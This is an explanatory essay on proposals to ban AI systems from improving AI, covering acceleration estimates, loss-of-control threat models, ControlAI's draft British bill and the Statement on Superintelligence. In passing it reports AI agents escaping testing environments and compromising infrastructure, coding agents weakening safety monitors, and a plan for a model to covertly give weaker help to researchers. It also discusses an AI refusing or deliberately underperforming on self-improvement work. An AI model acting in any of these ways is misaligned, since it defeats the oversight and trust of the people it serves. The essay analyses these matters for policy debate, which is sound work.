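# Proposals to ban AI systems from improving AI

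## What it means for AI to improve AI, and why Yoshua Bengio and others warn about it

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work better. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research their models carry out, and some campaigners, scientists and legislators want to regulate this by law.

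Some critics want to ban using AI to improve AI, whatever the result. Others want to ban the creation of superintelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by any method. The campaign group ControlAI proposed a ban of the first kind in *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its Statement on Superintelligence a year later, and in September 2026 legislators in London and Washington put forward bills.

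### Four practices under one name

AI companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some include any contribution by AI to building the next model, while others mean AI doing that work fully autonomously, according to *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. The first definition is too broad to be very useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that it would include almost every technology people have ever made.

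In its mild form, AI improving AI means a person using AI to write code. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the AP that researchers have worked this way for years, with one generation of models writing software for the next. AI now writes more of the code. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay, cites this figure.

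AI can also carry out an experiment or engineering job that a person chose. For example, Anthropic told investors that moving Claude to a new make of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months (transcribed in Willison, 2026). This year, it said, staff gave the job to the company's Mythos model, which had Claude running on AMD's chips in three days.

Choosing what to research is a larger step for AI, and the evidence on whether it can do this well is mixed. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI agents did badly on a harder test, described by Salvaggio. They were given the research questions behind unpublished papers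 submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and the papers' human authors graded their work. The agents could build the experimental setup, but they were poor at deciding which evidence would settle a question and at abandoning an approach that had plainly failed.

Finally, a system might redesign itself or its successor without anyone approving the change. This is what Good had in mind, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports that its systems do this.

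A ban on the method has to draw a line somewhere in this range. If it covers people who use AI to write code, it outlaws the industry's ordinary way of working. If it covers only unapproved self-modification, it forbids something the leading companies say they are not doing and allows everything that leads up to it.

### Where practice stands in late 2026

Most of the published figures describe AI doing work that a person assigned. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Fortune explained that "led" meant Claude completed most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

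In October, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, without human help. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that results were uneven, with a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise is not a reliable measure of improved ability.

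OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, describes a system that would work under human supervision. Some months earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had spoken of a "fully automated" researcher by the same date, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. A ban might well allow the supervised system and forbid the fully automated one. For now, people still choose the direction of the research. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 working days of work for each day worked by OpenAI's research staff, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

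METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much faster AI itself is improving by sending a small team into Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's central estimate was that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

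METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the company's pace has doubled, AI added about 0.8 times the former pace, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times that pace. If the pace has risen only to the lower figure of 1.4 times, AI added about a third of the former pace. The effect is real in both cases, but the first would worry a legislator much more.

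There are reasons to take the higher figure seriously. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, got a broadly compatible result from different data. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies more than a doubling of a researcher's effective output. His calculation relies on the doubtful assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

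Anthropic itself has acted as if the effect were real. In June 2026 it announced that Claude would deliberately give weaker help to people working on frontier model development, without telling them. The company backed down after researchers objected. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison, thought the policy was backwards and that a company that wants to slow the loop and has the best model should stop using that model for its own research.

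### Bengio's report and Bengio's own warnings

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, chairs the International AI Safety Report. The thirty countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned it. The first edition appeared in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026.

The House of Lords Library summarised the first edition's account of how people might lose control of AI. They could lose it passively, by ceasing to exercise proper oversight. The systems' decisions might be too fast or too opaque to follow, people might trust them too much, or competition might push organisations to automate more than they can supervise. They could also lose it actively, if a system undermines their control, either because someone designed it to or because its goals diverged from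 what its developers intended. The passive route bears most directly on automated AI research, since a company racing its rivals has a strong incentive to let AI agents work with little supervision.

The report was cautious about the likelihood of losing control. It found that some systems had "begun to display rudimentary versions" of the abilities needed to undermine oversight. Experts agreed at the end of 2025 that no system could yet undermine human control, the Library wrote, but they disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a serious risk. That consensus predates two developments in 2026. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and by November California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments. OpenAI was able to shut down the affected service and restore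 it under tighter restrictions, so these were not losses of control in the report's full sense, but the abilities the agents displayed were more than rudimentary.

The report weighs evidence and recommends no policy. People who cite it in favour of a ban can draw on its description of the danger, but the ban is their own proposal. Bengio has personally gone further. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement, which Salib (2024) quotes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He later signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

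Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the AP that fully autonomous self-improvement is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". AI companies are calmer but also acknowledge risks. OpenAI wrote in September that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic described how rare flaws in a model's goals could pass from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

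### The argument for a ban

Put as premises, the case runs like this:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Better systems do that research better, so the loop can speed up.
3. Progress could then outrun people's ability to check it.
4. The resulting harm could be irreversible.
5. So governments should stop the loop beforehand.

The 2026 figures are strong, though not conclusive, evidence that AI can do AI research, at least once someone has picked the question. Experts disagree about whether the harm could be irreversible. Even if all the premises are true, they don't justify a ban unless it would also work and have fewer downsides than the alternatives. The remaining premises, about the speed of the loop and the ability to check it, are the ones that current evidence can best inform.

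### Can the loop speed up?

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the best-known model of AI improving AI. The model assumes that AI has taken over all AI research and that the stock of computer chips is fixed, so progress can come only from better software. Better software speeds up research by providing more or better automated researchers, but each further improvement takes more work because researchers find the easy ones first.

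Whether progress accelerates depends on which force is stronger. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 times as much work as the last. But the workforce is itself software, so it has also doubled, and the next doubling takes only about 0.7 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

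Dividing the rate at which software has improved by the rate at which research effort has grown gives a historical estimate of *r*. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. The table combines that figure with three illustrative growth rates for research effort, and each case starts with a doubling time of six months.

| Research effort had doubled every | *r* | Successive software doublings take (months) | Time to a 16-fold gain |
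|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 15 months |
| 6 months | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 months |
| 4 months | 0.67 | 6, 8.5, 12, 17 | 43 months |

Forethought measures effort by the number of human researchers in the field and finds that software has probably improved faster than that number has grown. That would put *r* above 1, which means the loop would accelerate.

The six-month figure is not very firm. It is a compromise between an estimate of eight months, which leaves out gains made after a model's initial training, and one of about four months, which includes some savings unrelated to software. The eight-month estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If research effort had doubled yearly, *r* would be 2.4 at the fast end of that interval and 0.86 at the slow end, so the data are consistent with either an explosion or a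 fizzle.

A deeper objection is that past researchers also had more chips to experiment on each year, so some of the progress attributed in the model to their growing numbers may have come from the chips. With the chips held fixed, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Forethought replies that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. Anthropic's investor presentation describes a fourfold "compute multiplier" that lets 25 units of computing power do the work of 100. I think this reply is good for small experiments but weaker for ideas that can only be shown to work at the largest scale, where researchers tend to use any saved computing power for a bigger run.

 

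The acceleration at Anthropic does not settle the matter either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases where AI alone is enough to speed up progress, without growth in human labour or computing power, and warns against assuming that full automation guarantees it. Much like Forethought, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. It concludes that rapid progress can occur without a self-amplifying loop, and that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

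An advocate of a ban doesn't need to show that an explosion will happen, though. Forethought expects automated researchers to outnumber today's leading human researchers by orders of magnitude soon after full automation, which would speed up progress at once. Suppose the first doubling took 0.6 months instead of six. In the pessimistic row of the table, where *r* is 0.67, each later doubling would take longer, but software would still improve about a hundredfold in thirteen months before the pace fell back to a doubling every six months.

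### Would a capable AI decline to improve itself?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts the loop for a different reason. In the usual argument for AI risk, a highly capable system may have goals that conflict with ours, and almost any goal gives it reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. Salib points out that such a system would threaten a weaker AI just as much as it threatens people. For example, an AI that makes paper clips might build a stronger AI to collect steel, and the stronger one could start dismantling the hardware its maker runs on. Giving the stronger AI the same goal might not help, because the two would be rivals if each got credit only for the paper clips it made itself.

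Salib thinks that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which three abilities emerge: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. If it can recognise the danger before it can solve alignment, it has reason to wait. Salib considers this order likely because roughly human-level intelligence has been enough to recognise the problem but not to solve it. Salib also thinks AIs could coordinate to avoid an arms race more easily than people can, and predicts a plateau at around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

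AI systems mostly do not decide whether to improve AI, because today a person writes the prompt and the company chooses what to train. Salib's reasons would slow things down only if a system refused the work or quietly did it badly, and its developers would treat either as a fault to train out. If they failed, they would already have an AI that could defy them, which is worrying in itself. Salib concedes that humans might build dangerous superintelligence without AI's help. His argument gives reason to think a system is less likely to modify itself unprompted, but little reason to think a company is less likely to tell its models to build the next one.

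### Could progress outrun people's ability to check it?

OpenAI said in a September post that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace with AI progress, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is already getting harder. People also have less attention to give each task when agents do three days of work for every human workday, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI in the six months before the September post needed at least one human intervention. People cannot simply delegate the monitoring to AI agents either. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

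Outside checking is limited by secrecy and delay. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot examine the basis for METR's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it concerned. If Anthropic was working at double its old pace, it would have made about thirty-two weeks' worth of progress at the old pace in that time.

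The best reply is that the same loop can produce safety research. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, and its tally of work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracks. But OpenAI attributes that rise to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of the July security incident, so it reflects people's decision to put more effort into safety after something went wrong. Automation may one day make checking AI systems as easy as building them. However, Salvaggio's point about what current training rewards suggests it will struggle to judge whether a successor is safe to trust, because models improve fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can mark right or wrong, and this is not yet one of them.

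## ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs, from A Narrow Path to a draft British law

ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, which it believes could cause human extinction. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, assumes that this danger is real and proposes a response meant to last at least 20 years.

The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", governments would immediately pass laws and create institutions to keep anyone from developing AI that people cannot control. ControlAI expects that these measures, if carried out properly, would stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", would add international institutions so that the restrictions survive rivalry between states and rogue developers' attempts to evade them. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", researchers would use the time gained to develop a science of intelligence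 and build AI that is safe by design.

"No AIs improving AIs" is one of four prohibitions in Phase 0. A later ControlAI policy brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, lists it alongside bans on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that can escape its environment, and "unbounded" AI, for which nobody can make a robust argument that it won't use its dangerous capabilities.

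### Why ban the method as well as the result?

If superintelligence is already illegal, a separate rule against AI improving AI needs its own justification, and the brief's licensing scheme may provide one. ControlAI wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A data centre would need one if it could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. This second threshold is low, since a data centre running at exactly that speed would take over three years to reach the training threshold. The third licence covers applications built on a licensed model, with automatic approval for those that don't make it significantly more capable.

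Limits on computing power weaken as algorithms improve. If software efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates, then after two years 10^25 operations can do work that once took 16 times as many. If automated researchers cut the doubling time to three months, the same number of operations can do work that once took 256 times as many. A developer could stay under the threshold and still train a far more powerful model than the regulator meant to allow. Banning AI from improving AI would slow this, but human researchers would go on finding better algorithms. One early reader of *A Narrow Path* considered this the plan's main weakness, since monitoring large data centres does little to stop algorithmic progress.

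ControlAI would apply the four prohibitions even to models below the thresholds. A regulator could revoke an offender's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. But the brief is unclear about what the rule on improvement covers. In one place ControlAI proposes to prohibit "autonomous self-improvement", which the leading companies say they are not doing. In another it says AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", which would prohibit much of what those companies do every day.

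### The dispute over found systems

When ControlAI presented the plan online in 2024, one reader argued that the rule wasn't worth including because it would stop few dangers that the other three prohibitions missed, and because it would be too unpopular to enact unless lawmakers made it too weak to be useful. The reader preferred a less demanding plan that kept the other three prohibitions and relied more on reacting to dangers as they appeared.

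ControlAI replied that the rule covered only a very small subset of AI activities and spared most innocuous software. It applied only to "found systems", meaning AI that developers find through mathematical optimisation, as they do when they train a neural network. AI that people write by hand would be exempt.

The reply was that nearly all useful AI today is a found system. ChatGPT, for example, runs on numerical weights found by gradient descent, an optimisation method. A rule that exempts handwritten AI therefore exempts very little that an AI company would want to build.

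Both sides have a point, because the rule would affect AI users and AI developers differently. Most people who use AI do not use it to improve AI, so the rule would not affect them, and a model could still write a payroll program. For AI developers, limiting the rule to found systems barely reduces the burden, which has grown since 2024 now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. The later brief weakens the limit further by applying the rule to AI systems in general, "particularly those not directly written by humans".

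The other half of the objection, that the rule adds little to the other three, depends on how fast AIs can improve AIs. If progress is slow, a regulator can test each new model and halt development before superintelligence. If a company can make many months' worth of progress between tests, a ban on superintelligence alone may take effect too late, and also banning the method would add protection.

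### From a plan to a bill

ControlAI began lobbying Parliament with no contacts there, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. In January that year, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium by thanking the group for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

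In March, ControlAI and the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The group then drafted a full bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes it as a first step toward an international agreement. Sobel presented the bill to the Commons on 8 September.

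ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state. An AI system qualifies if it can seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. It does not have to outperform people at most cognitive tasks. A system that excels only at hacking might qualify, while one that excels at mathematics but poses no threat to the authorities would not.

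Press accounts of the bill that Sobel presented match this draft closely. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the same definition, with "capability" in place of "capabilities". *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) quotes a matching statement of purpose but omits the word "Security" from the bill's title. Neither quotation includes the clauses on automated research, so what follows describes ControlAI's draft.

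### Who steers the research

Section 6 of the draft defines a "precursor accelerant" as a scientific or technological aim that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible if someone achieved it. The Home Secretary would have to list automated AI research as one, and could add others with Parliament's approval. The draft defines automated AI research as the aim of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research and development "to a substantial extent". This work includes forming hypotheses, writing training code, generating data and designing chips.

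An AI system acts with material autonomy if it meets both parts of a test:

1. It determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
2. No person specified or approved those objectives, agenda, designs or methods before each material stage of direction or design.

The second part mostly determines what section 6 prohibits. An AI can think of the hypothesis, design the experiment and write the code, and the research is still lawful if a person approved each stage beforehand.

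The rule ControlAI defended in 2024 depended on what kind of system the AI was improving, while the bill's rule depends on who steers the research. This lets people go on using AI to write code, but it makes the rule harder to apply. An inspector can easily find out whether developers trained a system or wrote it by hand, but needs a record of who decided what, and when, to find out who steered a project.

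The draft law would probably prohibit some current practice, such as the research tasks that Claude mostly completes at Anthropic from a high-level prompt. A person who writes such a prompt specifies an objective but perhaps not the methods, and can supervise the work without approving each stage in advance. If Anthropic did that work in Britain, it would have to add approvals or risk prosecution.

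### The offences and the penalties

Section 14 makes it a crime to engage intentionally in automated AI research, whether or not anyone wanted to build superintelligence. Section 7 bans deliberately or recklessly developing superintelligence or facilitating its development, and names automated AI research as one way of facilitating it.

Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code is a defence to the deliberate offence in section 7. Section 6 does not exempt safety research either. Its list of activities includes devising evaluation methods and validating AI systems, which are central to checking whether a model is safe. Even the automated alignment research that OpenAI hopes for would need a person's approval before each material stage. This is a drawback, since safety research has to keep up with whatever progress the ban fails to stop.

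Even if a company's staff approved every experiment, the company would have to monitor the skills its models gained. The draft lists four "precursor skills": carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Work designed to materially improve any of them counts as facilitating superintelligence. If a skill improves materially as a side effect, the court presumes a substantial risk, but the prosecution must still show that the developer fell short of what a reasonable person would have done. Coding ability helps with cyberattacks, so these rules could affect ordinary model development more than section 6 does.

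Sections 17 and 18 set the same penalties for automated AI research as for building superintelligence. An individual could be imprisoned for life, and a company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, the maximum would be £1 billion, plus up to about £1.4 million for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to order relevant model weights, code and hardware to be forfeited and, unless investigators needed them, destroyed. The American bill would subject companies to a "corporate death penalty", according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office.

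Employees could also be liable. The draft law would treat anyone partly responsible for a company's offence as having committed it, unless they can show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

Under section 38, these rules apply only if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in Britain. A manager in California who directs agents in a British data centre could commit an offence. A London team that runs its agents on American servers might also commit one, because it organises the work in London. If the company moved the whole project abroad, the law would not apply.

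### Four cases

Read literally, the 2024 rule would forbid all four practices below when the AI being improved is a neural network, because in each, one trained system helps produce another. The bill distinguishes between the four practices.

Suppose an engineer specifies a training run in detail and an AI assistant writes the script. Helping to implement an AI system is on the section 6 list, but the work is lawful because the engineer settled the design and methods first. If the engineer had asked only for faster training and the assistant had picked a new training method, the engineer would need to approve that choice before starting the run.

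An agent that runs experiments overnight, choosing each one based on the last result, probably has material autonomy. The company could argue that someone approved the agenda in the evening. That would be convincing if the agenda was a list of twenty experiments that the agent simply ran, but much less so if it was an instruction to raise a benchmark score. Many cases would fall in between, and the draft does not define a "material stage".

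The company might have another defence. The draft defines automated AI research as an *aim of enabling* AI to do this work, which clearly covers a company that is building an autonomous researcher. A company that rents a finished agent and leaves it running could argue that it is only using the technology, not enabling it to do research. Section 14 refers to "activities", which suggests that the drafters meant to cover both cases, but a criminal law that carries a life sentence should make this explicit.

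A model that generates training data by an approved method is less likely to break the law. Suppose it writes a million practice problems for its successor. Generating data to improve AI is on the list, but a researcher approved the method in advance, so the work is lawful under section 6 even if nobody reads the problems. It could still break section 7 if the problems were designed to teach hacking. Allowing this is significant because training data is one way the inherited flaws that worry Anthropic could spread.

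The hardest case is a person who approves every proposal without reading it. Section 5, on precursor skills, addresses this kind of evasion by treating an AI as having a skill "independently" even when a person is involved, if that involvement is "nominal or perfunctory". Section 6 has no such wording and requires only that a person "specified or approved" the work in advance. A prosecutor could argue that approving a proposal means considering it. The defence could answer that the drafters ruled out nominal involvement in section 5 and would have done the same in section 6 if they had meant to. Courts tend to resolve real doubt about the scope of a criminal offence in the defendant's favour, so the defence would have the stronger argument.

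The weakness matters because people at a busy company are likely to end up approving proposals without reading them. Agents at OpenAI already do more work than the research staff, and someone who has to approve all of it will be tempted to skip the reading. ControlAI could fix this by copying the words from section 5 into section 6, though a court would then have to decide how carefully someone had read a proposal.

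### The bill's prospects

The bill is very unlikely to become law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short case for new legislation. Such bills rarely pass without government support, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose them to raise awareness. That seems to have been partly Sobel's aim, since Sobel argued in an article written before presenting the bill that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

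Three days after the bill's introduction, more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, Stan reports. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was scheduled for 13 November, but private members' bills are not guaranteed debating time on their scheduled dates.

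The government had already turned the bill down, telling Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. When it rejected an emergency "kill switch" that same week, it argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if they were available or under development elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The same argument applies to ControlAI's ban. Its draft bill tries to meet this objection by requiring the government to seek a worldwide ban and to convene ministers from other countries twice a year, but those countries could refuse to take part.

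In December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) describes a government struggling to decide how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

Prime Minister Burnham has since described the problem in terms close to ControlAI's. On 30 November he told a Commons committee that AI could soon improve itself "without human direction" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). He wants an international agreement that people will always keep control of AI. The bill's test of material autonomy is an attempt to write that principle into criminal law, which the government had declined to do in September.

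## The Statement on Superintelligence and bans on the result

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* came out on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until two conditions are met. Most scientists would have to agree that "it will be done safely and controllably", and there would have to be "strong public buy-in".

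The statement does not mention AI improving AI. If a government enacted it word for word, a company could hand all its research to AI agents as long as it stopped short of superintelligence. Building superintelligence would be illegal even without any help from AI. In 2026, the institute went on to call for limits on recursive self-improvement.

The word "development" is also ambiguous. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence, which might cover most work on large models. A narrower reading would cover only projects that aim at superintelligence. The statement's introductory note supports the narrower reading, since it welcomes AI tools and objects to companies' stated goal of building superintelligence. But a company could avoid a ban based on that goal by stating a different one.

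### What would lift the prohibition

The first condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not just that it could be. A researcher who knew of a safe method might still doubt that a company in a race would follow it. The statement also does not specify how safe is safe enough. One supportive commentary, *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, would accept a risk that is very low but above zero.

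In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, compares superintelligence to the first nuclear test in 1945. Before the test, some of the scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne argues that nobody can offer similar reassurance about superintelligence. Such a calculation might satisfy the statement's first condition, but the people who checked the bomb were also building it. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists have reached a consensus. AI company staff have relevant knowledge that a judging panel would otherwise lack, but they would also have a conflict of interest.

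The second condition, "public buy-in", is even vaguer. It could mean a favourable poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and the statement does not specify which country's public has to agree.

The signatories disagree about what they signed. The wording allows people who expect the conditions to be met one day to sign alongside people who hope they never will be. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but only a demand for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts "want to ban it". The actor Stephen Fry saw no need for superintelligence, while Bengio described what scientists must do to "safely advance" toward it. All four statements come from the launch announcement, republished by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

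### The signatories and the poll

The scientists on the list include Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio. The signatories from politics and the media include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The business figures Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson signed, as did three religious figures: the Pope's AI adviser, Paolo Benanti, and two American evangelical leaders. The artists include Fry and the singer Kate Bush. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

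Hinton's signature is evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous, while Bush's is at most evidence about the public mood.

The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000 signatures on launch day, and the institute's count had passed 15,000 by that evening. The total reached almost 65,000 within weeks and has since risen slowly to 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatures may not change what companies do. Semafor notes that Silicon Valley ignored the institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training.

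Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that the statement did not explain how to implement a prohibition and that implementing one would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Later events partly support Alexander's view. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the statement in the findings of his *AI Data Center Moratorium* bill, and in September 2026 he proposed a ban on superintelligence itself. But Ball's objection still holds, because the drafters of that ban ran into the difficulties he had in mind.

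The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. It found that 5% supported the current unregulated development of AI, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Tegmark's summary, "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", overstates the result, because the other 95% could include people with no opinion and people who would welcome superintelligence under regulation.

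The 64% figure is better evidence because it closely matches the statement's first condition. But the wording makes agreement easy, since few people will tell a pollster that a powerful technology should go ahead before anyone knows it is safe. The figure also doesn't measure what respondents would give up to stop the technology. A summary quoted under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) words the finding differently and describes respondents as wanting superhuman AI held back until it is "proven", which is a stricter test than scientific agreement.

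### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House of Representatives, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The Senate version is S. 5493, and its text is public.

The statement's prohibition could end once its conditions were met, but the bill would ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also temporarily pause advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the threshold at which ControlAI would require a licence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit their plans before development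 and get approval before public release.

This gives the sitting government a lot of control over the pause, with or without a scientific consensus. A president who distrusted AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, while one who wanted faster progress could fill them quickly and write lenient rules.

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sponsors also argue that they are only holding companies to promises they have already made. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards.

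Several employees of AI companies back the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to act on superintelligence, declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary" (*AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress and will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027.

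### Would today's models be illegal?

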